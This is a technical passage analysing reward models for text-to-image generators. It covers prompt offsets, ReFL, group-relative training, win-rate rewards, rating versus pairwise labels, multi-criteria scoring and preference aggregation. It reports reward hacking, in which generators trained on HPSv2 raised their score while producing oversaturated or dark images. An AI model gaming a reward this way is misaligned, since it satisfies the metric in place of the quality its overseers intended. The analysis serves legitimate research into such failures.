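The offset shifts all the generators in a column by the same amount, so it could explain Openjourney's entire drop from 0.26 to −0.05 but not its fall in the ranking. DALL·E 2 gained 0.63 points relative to Openjourney between the two tests.

Differences other than the prompts could also have contributed to that change. For the user prompts, Xu and colleagues scored 1,000 images per generator at about 512 × 512 pixels. For COCO, they used 30,000 images at 256 × 256 pixels, with a guidance scale chosen by a search over five values. Any of these differences could help or hurt a generator, so comparing Openjourney's result on user prompts with DALL·E 2's result on COCO would mix their effects with the offset.

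The offset can also make a scorer seem better at telling images apart than it is. Xu and colleagues pooled each generator's 1,000 scores, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and found that the middle half of ImageReward's scores covered a wider range than CLIP's. They conclude that ImageReward distinguishes better between individual images. But the pooled scores are for images from 100 prompts, so part of the range may come from differences between prompts. The range of scores within each prompt would be better evidence.

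### Thresholds for data filtering

Whether an image passes a fixed cutoff depends on the offset and scale of the scores, neither of which matters when picking the best image for a prompt. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt can admit or exclude all its images, and rescaling the scores moves every image relative to the cutoff. A cutoff of 28 on HPSv2 therefore has no standard meaning such as "most people would find this acceptable", a judgment the annotators were never asked to make.

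Ma and colleagues kept the top 10% of photographs within each category, so an offset shared by a whole category didn't affect which photographs they kept. Their aesthetics predictor doesn't take prompts as input, but the same method would work for a score that depends on the prompt. Prompts within a category can still have different offsets, so a filter for generated images would work better if it ranked the images for each prompt separately.

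That isn't possible when every image has its own caption, as in most collections of photographs. One could instead have a generator make eight reference images for the caption and subtract their average score from the photograph's score. The offset then cancels exactly, and the result is how far the photograph scores above or below that generator's usual images for the caption. This method requires eight extra images per caption. It also introduces a new bias, because a poor picture of a horned cat could get a high result if the generator's horned cats are worse.

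## What happens when a generator is trained on these scores?

Training a generator on the scores takes hundreds of steps, each with new images, and can turn a small error in the score into a visible change in every image. A data filter, by contrast, uses each score once and does not change the generator. The harm from an error in the score depends partly on how training converts scores into weight changes.

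### ReFL: following the slope of the score

A reward model is a neural network, so one can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score. The generator is a network too, and the calculation can continue back to its weights. Xu and colleagues do this in ReFL, in rounds of four steps:

1. The generator trains on a batch of ordinary captioned images, which helps it keep its general abilities.
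2. It starts a new image from noise for a user's prompt and stops at a random point in the last ten of 40 denoising steps.
3. It takes one more denoising step and predicts the finished image directly from there.
4. ImageReward scores the predicted image, and the gradient of the score flows back through that single denoising step to the generator's weights.

Sending the gradient back through all 40 steps would take far more memory. Stopping much earlier wouldn't work because the predicted image is still too rough to judge. For one landscape prompt with several starting noises, every prediction from the first 15 steps scored low. The better images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores mostly separated good images from bad ones. Xu and colleagues also tried using only the last step, but training became unstable and the results were bad.

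They pass the score through a ReLU, a function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, and multiply the result by 0.001. Taken literally, minimising that loss would push good scores down. A working version has to reverse the sign and subtract the score from a constant c (possibly zero), which the paper doesn't state:

loss = 0.001 × max(0, c − r(x, y))

The prompt offset g(x) mostly does no harm here. The generator can change the image y but not the prompt x, so adding g(x) to the score does not change the gradient used to train it.

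The cut-off at c is the exception. If c is 2 and a picture of the horned cat scores 1.5, training pushes the score up. If the prompt's offset were higher by 1, the same picture would score 2.5, its loss would be zero, and it would no longer affect the generator. A high offset can therefore take a prompt out of training early, and a low one can keep it in even after its images are as good as those for other prompts. How often this happens depends on c. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator in these experiments, averaged 0.13 on users' prompts, so a cut-off at 0 would probably give zero loss to many of its images, and a cut-off at 2 to far fewer.

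Judges preferred ReFL's images to the original generator's in 58.5% of comparisons on 90 deliberately difficult prompts, about the same as on ordinary ones. RAFT, which repeatedly fine-tunes the generator on its own top-scoring images, did much worse with the same reward model. Its images won 49.9% of comparisons with the original generator's after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Xu and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting.

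### Group-relative training

Reinforcement learning doesn't need the slope of the score. It needs only a number for each finished image, so the reward can come from any kind of judge. In the group-relative version, known as GRPO, the generator makes a group of G images for one prompt. Training then converts each score R into an advantage:

advantage of image i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

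Training makes the denoising path behind each image more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A flow matching generator normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise, so there are no probabilities to change. Flow-GRPO therefore adds fresh noise during sampling, which makes each step a draw from a bell curve whose centre the generator sets. Training moves the centre towards draws that led to high-scoring images. Training also caps how much one update can gain from changing a step's probability.

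Subtracting the group mean removes the prompt offset completely, and there is no cut-off to bring it back. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores as well, which is convenient because no two reward models use the same units. But it also removes the size of the gaps:

| Scores of four images | Standard deviation | Advantages | Predicted share preferring the best to the worst |
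|---|---|---|---|
| 10.01, 10.00, 9.99, 10.00 | 0.007 | 1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 | 50.5% |
| 12, 10, 8, 10 | 1.41 | 1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 | 98.2% |

Training treats the two groups identically, even though the model predicts that people would be almost evenly split between the best and worst images in the first group, and that nearly everyone would prefer the best image in the second.

If the tiny gaps are random noise, they mostly cancel out over many groups and just slow training down. A consistent bias is worse because it doesn't cancel out. Suppose the score equals real quality plus a bonus of 0.1 for each standard deviation of extra colour saturation, and saturation has nothing to do with quality. Early in training, the standard deviation of quality within a group is 1, and the correlation between an image's advantage and its saturation is only about 0.1. Later, the images in a group are almost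 equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The bonus hasn't changed, but the correlation is now about 0.89, so training mostly selects for saturation. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the bonus would push the generator towards saturation equally strongly in both cases.

One remedy is to subtract each group's own mean but divide by the standard deviation of all the scores in the batch. For the eight scores above, that standard deviation is 1.00, so the advantages become 0.01, 0, −0.01, 0 for the first group and 2, 0, −2, 0 for the second. *Think Before You Score* used a global standard deviation to train two of its three text-to-image generators, but didn't test the effect of that choice separately.

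### Replacing scores with win rates

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the amplified gaps an "illusory advantage". They blame it for reward hacking, in which training raises the score without raising the quality it was meant to measure. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the score kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores single images, the images grew unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores were closer together within a group than UnifiedReward's, and reward hacking started sooner with it. This fits their explanation, but the two scorers differ in many other ways.

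The alternative uses a pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, to compare every pair among the eight images for a prompt. Each image's reward is its win rate across its seven comparisons, and these rewards are normalised within the group as before. All eight images start from the same noise and differ only because of the noise added later, which probably makes them more alike and their scores more tightly clustered.

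Wang and colleagues trained every version on the same 5,000 prompts. They tested the versions on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts with one to five specific requirements each. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers yes or no to whether an image meets each requirement, and it matched the majority of five human annotators on 83% of 400 such checks. GenEval, an older benchmark, tests whether images show the requested objects, counts, colours and positions.

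| Reward for training FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | Average PickScore | Average ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores added | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
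| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

Training on HPSv2 made the generator worse at following prompts on both benchmarks, yet its average PickScore and ImageReward went up. Checking one preference score against another is therefore a weak way to detect such a decline, at least when both scoring models were trained on similar votes.

The fifth row gives the most informative comparison. Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward as the scorer, compared its scores for every pair of images, and trained on the resulting win rates. This raised the UniGenBench result by 0.70 points. Switching to the pairwise judge, a different model that takes both images as input and reasons before choosing, added another 5.14. Using win rates therefore accounted for about an eighth of the total gain. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of comparing both images directly from the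 effect of reasoning first.

Wang and colleagues nonetheless see the change of objective as the key stabilising factor, because the dark drift eased visibly once they converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates. Example images support this, but their explanation is incomplete. They argue that win rates help because they spread out between 0 and 1 instead of clustering, but the normalisation then divides by that spread, which cancels the effect. If ties don't count as wins, the scores 10.01, 10.00, 9.99, 10.00 and the scores 12, 10, 8, 10 both give win rates of 1, 1/3, 0, 1/3, so the two groups again end up with identical advantages (1.61, −0.23, −1.15, −0.23).

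Converting scores to win rates changes the spacing within a group. If four images score 10.00, 10.01, 10.02 and 14.00, normalised scores give the last image an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Win rates give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The highest-scoring image has less influence, which might slow a drift towards extreme colours. But the trivial differences among the other three now count for more, so it isn't clear in advance whether the conversion helps overall.

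Random mistakes by the judge matter less. When Wang and colleagues flipped a tenth of its choices at random during training, the generator's UniGenBench result fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above every version trained on scores. The experiment didn't cover a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

### Ratings instead of choices

*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, from the following year, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the makers of ImageReward, compared training a reward model on ratings with training it on pairs, and preferred ratings.

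The first reward model learned from choices between two images, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second learned from annotators' ratings of single images on a scale from 1 to 5. It assigns a probability to each rating, and its score is the average rating weighted by those probabilities. If it gives a probability of 0.1 to a 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the image scores 4.2. Training penalises the squared difference between this score and the human rating.

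This second loss penalizes prompt offsets. Suppose an image has a human rating of 4 and the model also gives it a 4. Adding 1 to all scores for that prompt raises the loss on this image from 0 to 1. However, annotators may use the rating scale differently, a problem that comparisons avoid.

Xu, Gao and colleagues started both reward models from the same vision-language model architecture, targeted aesthetic quality and visual texture with both, and drew the images from a common pool of recent generators. They say that this isolates the effect of the training method, but the annotators' criteria also differed. Annotators rated single images on quality (such as lighting, colour and texture) and fidelity (such as correct structure and freedom from artifacts). Annotators who compared pairs prioritised fit to the prompt, then distortion, then texture, then aesthetic appeal. A beautiful image of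 a cat without horns could therefore lose its pair if the prompt asked for horns, and still get a 5 for quality. Xu, Gao and colleagues reply that images from good generators usually fit the prompt and have no distortions, so annotators choose between them on texture and appeal.

The labels also contain different amounts of information. Two ratings from 1 to 5 have 25 possible outcomes, while a choice between two images has only two. A pair rated 5 and 4 and a pair rated 2 and 1 would both become "the first image is better". Xu, Gao and colleagues credit the success of ratings to this richer signal. The comparison therefore tests the type of label and the loss together. To test the loss alone, one could convert the ratings into pairwise choices, train a Bradley-Terry model on them, and see whether it still does worse.

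The published evidence for the comparison is a figure showing images for three prompts: an autumn hillside, a lighthouse at dawn and a doctor in a clinic. According to Xu, Gao and colleagues, the generator trained on the ratings model shows finer texture and fewer artifacts. They report no win rate or benchmark result for the two versions. The full system has measured results, including a rise from 1115 to 1193 on a public leaderboard where users vote between anonymous images. On the usual Elo scale, a 78-point lead corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons with the generator before this training. That supports the training procedure as a whole but doesn't show that ratings work better than pairs.

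The two papers don't contradict each other, even though one favours comparisons and the other ratings. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues replaced a reward model that scored the generator's images one by one with a judge that compares them directly. Xu, Gao and colleagues changed what annotators record, and their generator still receives one score per image. Their losing "pairwise" model is a scalar reward model like ImageReward, so it too scores each image separately. Their result is therefore no evidence against using win rates from a judge that compares images, nor does *Pref-GRPO* provide evidence that choices make better training labels than ratings.

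Xu, Gao and colleagues still normalise scores within each group, which discards the absolute level that the ratings provided. If an image's rating of 4 becomes an advantage of 0.3, the 4 is no longer available in training. Ratings can therefore help the generator only by improving the order or spacing of images for the same prompt, or through the choice of prompts.

Xu, Gao and colleagues do use the size of the gaps when they choose prompts. Before training, they generate a group of images for each prompt with the original generator, and drop the prompt if the highest and lowest combined rewards are too close. They would drop a prompt whose images scored 10.01, 10.00, 9.99 and 10.00, and probably keep one whose images scored 12, 10, 8 and 10. This reduces the amplification problem at the start, but the gaps can shrink as the generator improves. They also normalise several rewards separately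 before adding them up, so a prompt can pass the filter because some of its images fit it better than others, while normalisation still amplifies tiny differences in aesthetic score.

Their other safeguard was to train on only some of the denoising steps, mostly early ones, when the image is still very noisy and its overall layout takes shape. Training on all 40 led to reward hacking within a few iterations. ReFL trains on the last ten steps because it scores the image partway through denoising and needs it to be recognisable by then. Group-relative training scores the finished image and can assign that image's advantage to any step, so it can train on early ones.

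### The cost of comparing every pair

Scoring a group of G images takes G evaluations, while comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2, or G(G − 1) if each pair is judged in both orders.

| Images per prompt | Single scores | All pairs, one order | All pairs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 24 | 24 | 276 | 552 |

Waiting time grows more slowly than the number of evaluations because many evaluations can run at once. Wang and colleagues measured the time per training step using four GPUs for training and four for the rewards. With eight images per prompt, a step took 3 seconds with scores and 7 seconds with win rates. With 16 images, it took 5 seconds with scores and 22 seconds with win rates. Their request counts correspond to evaluating each pair in only one order.

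The order of the images can greatly affect a judge's choice. *Think Before You Score* reports a test in which general vision-language models judged pairs of edited images twice, with the images swapped the second time. Qwen3.5-9B changed its choice on 54.7% of the pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected from random choices. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so on 25.5%. A judge trained for the task may be more consistent. But if training code always shows image 1 first to a judge that favours the first position, image 1's win rate will be too high. Randomizing the order turns this bias into noise. Judging each pair in both orders largely cancels the bias but requires twice as many judgments.

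Comparing each image with one reference image takes far fewer evaluations (G − 1 if the reference comes from the group), but the rewards then depend on which image is the reference.

### Learning from pairs, scoring one image at a time

*Think Before You Score* cites cost and inconsistency as reasons to keep single-image scores, but trains its thinking reward model partly on pairs. The model first learns from about 48,000 scored examples of image generation and editing. For each image, it lists what to check, checks each item, and gives a score from 0 to 10. A second stage uses about 4,000 preference pairs to refine the scores.

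In this second stage, the model writes eight separate evaluations of each image in a pair, without access to the other image. An evaluation of the preferred image earns a reward of 1 if its score exceeds the worse image's average score by more than a margin, and 0 otherwise. An evaluation of the worse image earns 1 if its score is below the preferred image's average by more than the same margin, and 0 otherwise. For image generation, the margin is 0.05 on normalised scores. If the worse image averages 0.65, for example, scores of 0.72 and 0.95 for the preferred image both earn a reward of 1.

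A Bradley-Terry reward would favour the 0.95, because it keeps growing as the gap between the two scores widens. When the researchers tried one, the scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale. With a fixed margin, the model gets no extra reward for widening the gap once it is wide enough, so it has no incentive to give a slightly better image of a cat a 10 and the other image a 0.

The second stage raised accuracy only slightly, from 65.8% to 67.9% on the text-to-image pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, excluding pairs where the model gave both images the same score. These ties made up 20.7% of the pairs, and counting them as half right gives a rise from 62.8% to 63.9%. On GenAI-Bench, the model reaches 68.4% with half credit for ties, below the 70.8% reported for HPSv3, whose continuous scores should rarely tie.

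However, ties can help when training a generator, because if two nearly identical images have the same score, there is no difference between their scores for the normalisation to amplify.

Group-relative training with the model as the reward and 24 images per prompt raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.73. *Pref-GRPO*'s pairwise judge produced a similar gain on the same generator, but the training settings differ too much for a fair comparison. All these runs use the finished reward model, so they don't show whether the pair stage of its training helped the generator.

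The researchers also tracked how much the scores varied within a group while training an image editor. After 300 steps, the standard deviation had fallen by 14.9% with their reward model and by 50.5% with EditScore, a reward model eight times as large. They regard the greater remaining variation as a better training signal. But the two trained editors performed almost equally well, scoring 4.52 and 4.51 on one benchmark, and the one trained with EditScore did slightly better on another. A wider spread of scores doesn't by itself make a better generator, since the images may differ in ways that people don't care about.

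## What is lost when one number stands for several criteria and many people?

Training a generator to raise a score builds the priorities behind that score into the generator. Many of those priorities come from the written guides that annotators followed.

### Trade-off rules for annotators

Wu and colleagues ask their annotators to rank images by both "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", but don't tell them which to follow when the two conflict. For example, an annotator might love pixel art but know that most people don't.

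Their rule for weighing looks against the prompt is clearer. Annotators judge by looks first, as with the elf-eared cat, and go by the prompt only when the looks are close. The rule's example is a prompt for a ginger-haired mouse mechanic. If two pictures are about equally attractive, annotators should choose the one that fits the description.

An annotator who follows this rule literally can produce a cycle like the earlier one with horns and blur. Several losses in looks can each be too small to decide a comparison, so the image with the better fit wins each time. Together, though, the losses can be large enough to reverse the result when the annotator compares the first and last images. The annotator still has to submit a ranking, and the guide has no rule for which judgement to drop.

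Xu and colleagues gave ImageReward's annotators four rules:

1. Fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than fit to the prompt.
2. An image that clearly fits the prompt better can still win if it is only slightly worse on fidelity and harmlessness. This exception doesn't cover sensitive content or malformed human bodies.
3. If two images fit equally well but are harmful in different ways, the one more likely to harm users ranks lower. If that is unclear, they tie.
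4. Repeated objects or body parts are a milder fault. But if two images fit about equally well, the more realistic one should still rank at least a step higher.

Under the second rule, a slightly blurred cat with horns should beat a sharp cat without them. Under the HPSv2 guide, the result depends on whether the annotator thinks the two images still look about equally good despite the blur. HPSv3's training data includes both datasets, as well as choices by app users who followed no guide, but the model's input doesn't include which rules a voter followed.

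ImageReward's annotators rated images for fit to the prompt and fidelity, ticked boxes for harmful content, and ranked the images. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the ratings. Xu and colleagues trained the model on the rankings alone, so an image that won with a 7 for fit and a 4 for fidelity has the same effect on the loss as one that won with a 4 for fit and a 7 for fidelity.

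### Two criteria in one score

Suppose that one image has a rating of 0.9 for fit and 0.4 for beauty, and another has 0.4 for fit and 0.9 for beauty. Let w be the weight of fit:

score = w × fit + (1 − w) × beauty

With w = 0.5, both images score 0.65. You can't work out the ratings from that score alone, because every pair of ratings that adds up to 1.3 gives the same score. You can't work out the weights either, because with w = 0.3, an image rated 0.3 for fit and 0.8 for beauty also scores 0.65.

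The right weight w can depend on the prompt. A labelled diagram of the heart is useless if the labels are wrong, so w might be 0.8. For a dreamy phone wallpaper, 0.2 might be better.

| Weight of fit | Image with fit 0.9, beauty 0.4 | Image with fit 0.4, beauty 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (diagram) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (equal) | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 (wallpaper) | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The first image leads by w − 0.5, so any fixed weight either favours the same kind of image for both prompts or produces a tie for both. A scalar reward model takes the prompt as input, so it could learn to give fit more weight when the prompt asks for a diagram. But it can learn this only if the annotators judged that way, and a rule that puts looks first for every prompt makes that less likely. The prompt may also leave out the image's purpose, as in "A human heart", which could be for a biology worksheet or a tattoo.

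Some images can never come first under a weighted sum, whatever the weight. A third image rated 0.6 on both criteria always scores 0.6, while the better of the other two always scores at least 0.65. Someone who needs a picture that is decent on both criteria would still choose the third image. A different formula, such as taking the lower of the two ratings, would rank it first and still return one number, so the problem here is the weighted sum and not the use of a single score.

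### MPS: one model, four scores

Measuring how often criteria conflict requires separate judgements of the same images for each criterion. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected such judgements on a large scale in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* and used them to train a model called MPS.

Their dataset has 918,315 pairs of images, made by nine generators from 66,389 prompts. In four fifths of the pairs, the images come from different generators. Three annotators judged each pair on three criteria and overall:

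- Aesthetics covers composition, light, colour, style and atmosphere.
- Detail quality covers texture, blur, and distorted faces, hands or objects.
- Semantic alignment covers whether the image shows the right things, in the right number and position.
- The overall assessment combines these with the annotator's own taste.

Each annotator rated both images from 1 to 5 on each criterion. Zhang and colleagues turned the two ratings into a win or a tie and averaged the results over the three annotators. They also checked a fifth of the annotations and sent back those that differed strongly from an inspector's.

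MPS takes an image, a prompt and a list of words that stands for the criterion. For aesthetics, the list is light, color, clarity, tone, style, ambiance and artistry. For alignment, it is quantity, attributes, position, number and location. The overall list contains all 20 words from the three criteria.

The model works out how closely each word of the prompt relates to the words on the list. It then masks the unrelated prompt words by adding negative infinity to their attention values, which makes their weight exactly zero. The image features can therefore draw only on the remaining words. For "a grey cat with two horns in warm evening light", the aesthetics list might keep "grey", "warm" and "light", and the alignment list might keep "two". The final score is

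S(x, y | c) = α (f · t)

where c is the criterion, f is the combined summary of the image and the unmasked words, t is CLIP's summary of the whole prompt, and α is a learned multiplier. Because t contains the whole prompt, the masked words still have some influence. Training adds up the Bradley-Terry losses for the four headings. MPS is thus four scalar scorers in one network, and each of its scores has the same free prompt offset as an ImageReward score.

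Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 10,000 held-out pairs. A model with only one score had to use it for all four headings.

| Model | Overall | Aesthetics | Alignment | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.7% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 61.7% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 62.9% | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.3% |
| ImageReward | 67.5% | 74.8% | 75.3% | 58.3% |
| PickScore | 69.5% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| MPS's network without the criterion as input | 74.1% | 71.8% | 73.0% | 58.8% |
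| Four MPS networks, one per heading | 73.5% | 80.5% | 79.7% | 76.8% |
| MPS | 74.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

(The table omits HPSv2 because its published figures are almost identical to those of its predecessor HPS under every heading. That looks like a copying error, since the two differ by ten points on HPSv2's own test set.)

ImageReward and PickScore do much worse on detail than on any other criterion. An annotator who notices a mangled hand may still prefer that image overall, and training only on overall choices doesn't require a model to keep track of the hand. Adding the criterion as input raises accuracy on detail from 58.8% to 85.2% but overall accuracy by only 0.1 points, so overall accuracy alone would barely show the improvement.

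Much of the improvement on detail, which Zhang and colleagues credit to the mask, probably comes from the labels, because a separate network trained only on the detail labels already gets 76.8%. The joint model adds another 8.4 points, and learning all the criteria together may have contributed to that gain.

### How often the criteria disagree

The paper has no table showing how often the image that wins on one criterion, such as detail, also wins overall. Its argument that the criteria differ rests on correlation plots and the weak results of single-score models. However, the aesthetics predictor's accuracies give a lower limit on how often the aesthetics and overall labels differ. The predictor picks the same image from a pair whichever labels it is tested on, and it matches the aesthetics labels on 82.9% of the pairs and the overall labels on 62.9%. It must therefore be right about aesthetics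 and wrong about the overall winner on at least 20% of the pairs, and the two labels differ on all of those pairs.

The same subtraction gives at least 19% for alignment and overall preference (using CLIP), 21% for alignment and detail, and 22.5% for aesthetics and detail. This assumes that all four accuracies come from the same pairs. If ties earned half points, these minimums apply to the average distance between labels, with a tie counted as half a win. The actual rates could be much higher. Only three people judged each pair, so some of the disagreement must be noise.

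Even a perfect predictor of the aesthetics labels would therefore match the overall labels at most 80% of the time. Similarly, when Xu and colleagues mixed CLIP's score with the aesthetics predictor's, the mixture predicted their annotators' choices more accurately than either score alone, but much less accurately than ImageReward.

MPS is also less accurate on overall preference (74.2%) than on any single criterion (about 84% to 85%). People may largely agree on which hand is malformed and which image shows two boats, but disagree on how much a bad hand matters. The overall label reflects both kinds of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed on each criterion, which would test this explanation.

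### Three groups and a cycle

People can disagree in ways that no set of scores can represent, even if each person is perfectly consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank images A, B and C as follows:

- Group 1: A, B, C
- Group 2: B, C, A
- Group 3: C, A, B

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each pair of groups forms a two-thirds majority. Voting theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle.

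The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three images the same score, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. A gets 2/3 of the votes against B, which is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 more than predicted, and 1/3 of the votes against C, which is 1/6 less. These differences cancel in the gradient for A's score, and the same happens for B and C. Each person here has a clear first and last choice, but training would give the same three scores if everyone were indifferent between the images.

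A pairwise judge could predict the majority for every pair and match two thirds of individual votes. A scalar model can predict the majority for at most two of the three pairs, so it matches at most 56% of the votes.

If group 1 makes up 40% of the people and the others 30% each, the scores are no longer equal. They come out at about 0.13 for A, 0 for B and −0.13 for C:

| Preference | Actual share | Bradley-Terry prediction |
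|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 53% |
| B over C | 70% | 53% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

A gets the highest score even though 60% of people prefer C to A. Nobody seems to have measured how common such cycles are among generated images. This could be done with HPSv2's test set, since ten people ranked the images for each of its 400 prompts.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

A theorem about preference learning explains why A comes first. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes the voter's identity and mood, the purpose of the picture and the annotation guide.

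They prove that training with the Bradley-Terry loss then ranks the alternatives by their Borda count, the average probability that an alternative beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter's ranking gives each candidate points according to their position. In the 40-30-30 example, A beats B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.4, an average of 0.55. B's average is 0.50 and C's is 0.45, so the order is A, B, C.

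Training stops changing an image's score when its predicted wins over all the other images add up to its actual wins. Raising the score raises the image's predicted chance of beating each of the others, so an image with more actual wins needs a higher score for the two totals to match.

The proof assumes unlimited votes and pairs drawn uniformly at random from all the alternatives. It also assumes that the model can give any alternative any score, with a small penalty on large scores so that there is only one best solution. Image data meet these conditions only in part. In HPSv2's training data, every pair within a group of four images appears once, but only one person ranked each group. In Pick-a-Pic, the winner stays on screen, so popular images appear in more comparisons. One network also scores all the images, so votes on one image affect the scores of similar images. The Borda count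 is therefore an inexact guide to how the scores combine people's tastes.

The order of two images can therefore depend on a third. Without B, C would score higher than A, because 60% prefer it. Adding B reverses the order, though nobody has changed their mind about A or C. So the choice of generators for the training images can affect which of two styles scores higher.

Pairwise votes also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose everyone rates a pumpkin on a Halloween invitation 6 out of 10. A realistic spider gets a 7 from 80% of people and a 1 from the 20% who can't stand spiders. The pumpkin has the higher average rating, 6.0 against 5.8. But the spider wins 80% of the votes, which puts its Bradley-Terry score 1.39 above the pumpkin's.

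Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry order matches the order of average liking if people's deviations from the average are independent across the alternatives and follow the same distribution for each one, and if a further mild condition holds. The spider and the pumpkin don't meet the same-distribution condition, because people disagree about the spider but agree about the pumpkin. The two orders can conflict even if the majority prefers the alternative with the higher average liking in every pair. No learning method can always recover the order of average liking from comparisons alone, however many votes it has.

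Ignoring how strongly people feel can also be an advantage because, as the paper points out, catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. With ratings, a few people who give every watercolour a 1 could outweigh a mildly favourable majority, whereas in comparisons each of them has only one vote per pair.

But voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. Someone who loves A and finds B almost as good can help A by ranking B last. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but a public site whose votes decide how generators are ranked might attract people with a reason to.

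Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested how combining labels that follow different criteria affects a reward model for text. Some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers, and others the more harmless. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, one trained on the harmlessness labels in 3.7%, and one trained on both in 25.1%.

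Next they trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer, much like HPSv3's mean and spread, and ranked answers by a value near the bottom of that distribution. In one version this cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. A similar rule for images would rank the pumpkin higher, if the model had learned how much people disagree about spiders.

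### How much do people's tastes differ?

Annotators may disagree because their tastes differ or just because they are careless. Wu and colleagues write that the two causes are usually hard to tell apart in their dataset, and they didn't record which annotator made which choice. The test is whether a person's past choices help predict their later ones, which random errors wouldn't do.

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, ran this test on 631 Pick-a-Pic users. They began with about 512 visual attributes, such as art styles, colour palettes and moods. A vision-language model marked which of these were present in each of 50,000 images, and a second network compressed the marks into 50 dimensions. A third network learned to score any image on the 50 dimensions. A user's personal score for an image is the weighted sum

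r_u(x, y) = λ_u · s(x, y)

where s is the list of 50 dimension scores and λ_u is the user's own list of 50 weights. Bai and colleagues fitted the weights to each user's past choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. They also pulled each user's weights towards a shared average, which helps when a user has made few choices. For every user, they set aside 50 pairs for testing.

The model predicted 77.1% of the held-out choices with personal weights and 69.5% with a single set of weights for everyone. Personal weights helped both users with few training pairs and users with many, by 5.5 to 7.9 points.

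Some of this gain may not be due to taste. Pick-a-Pic's users write their own prompts, so someone who always asks for anime portraits will get weights that suit anime portraits, whether or not their taste is unusual. The winning image also stays for the next round, so the same image can appear in both a user's training pairs and their test pairs. Bai and colleagues describe splitting the data by pairs and don't mention keeping training and test prompts separate. The 631 users are also the more active ones, since each needed more than 60 choices to be included. Testing on prompts unlike any the user had written before would show how much of the gain is due to taste.

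Pairs on which two users chose opposite images are a stricter test, because both users saw the same prompt and images. A score shared by everyone gets exactly half of these choices right, since it agrees with one user and disagrees with the other. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) reports 61.4% for a personalised model on about 71,700 such choices, and 55.2% on 13,000 choices by users who weren't in the training data. So at least some of the disagreement is stable personal taste. But the gain over chance falls from about 11 points to about 5 for new users, and even for known users the model gets nearly four in ten choices wrong.

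General scores can miss improvements that suit an individual user's taste. Bai and colleagues used the personal weights to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5 by adjusting its starting noise. GPT-5.5, given a profile of each user's earlier choices, picked the personalised image over the ordinary one in 63.0% of comparisons. PickScore gave the personalised image the higher score in only 47.6%. The judge was a model rather than the users, so the 63.0% needs checking with real people. If the result holds up, a developer who evaluated the method with PickScore would conclude that it had not improved the images.

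### Whose disagreement gets removed

Researchers often remove disagreement from the data before training. The filter that Ma and colleagues applied to their new pairs keeps most pairs in which one image has a fault, such as a cat with a fifth leg, but discards pairs whose styles divide people, such as a photograph and a watercolour that split them 60 to 40.

The model then learns a lot about legs and little about how people feel about watercolours, but it still has to score every watercolour based on whatever pairs remain. If the watercolours in the dataset happen to have more malformed animals, they will lose more of the lopsided pairs, and the model may learn to score watercolours lower in general. HPSv3's votes from Pick-a-Pic and Midjourney users partly offset this, since each comes from one person and didn't have to pass the agreement test.

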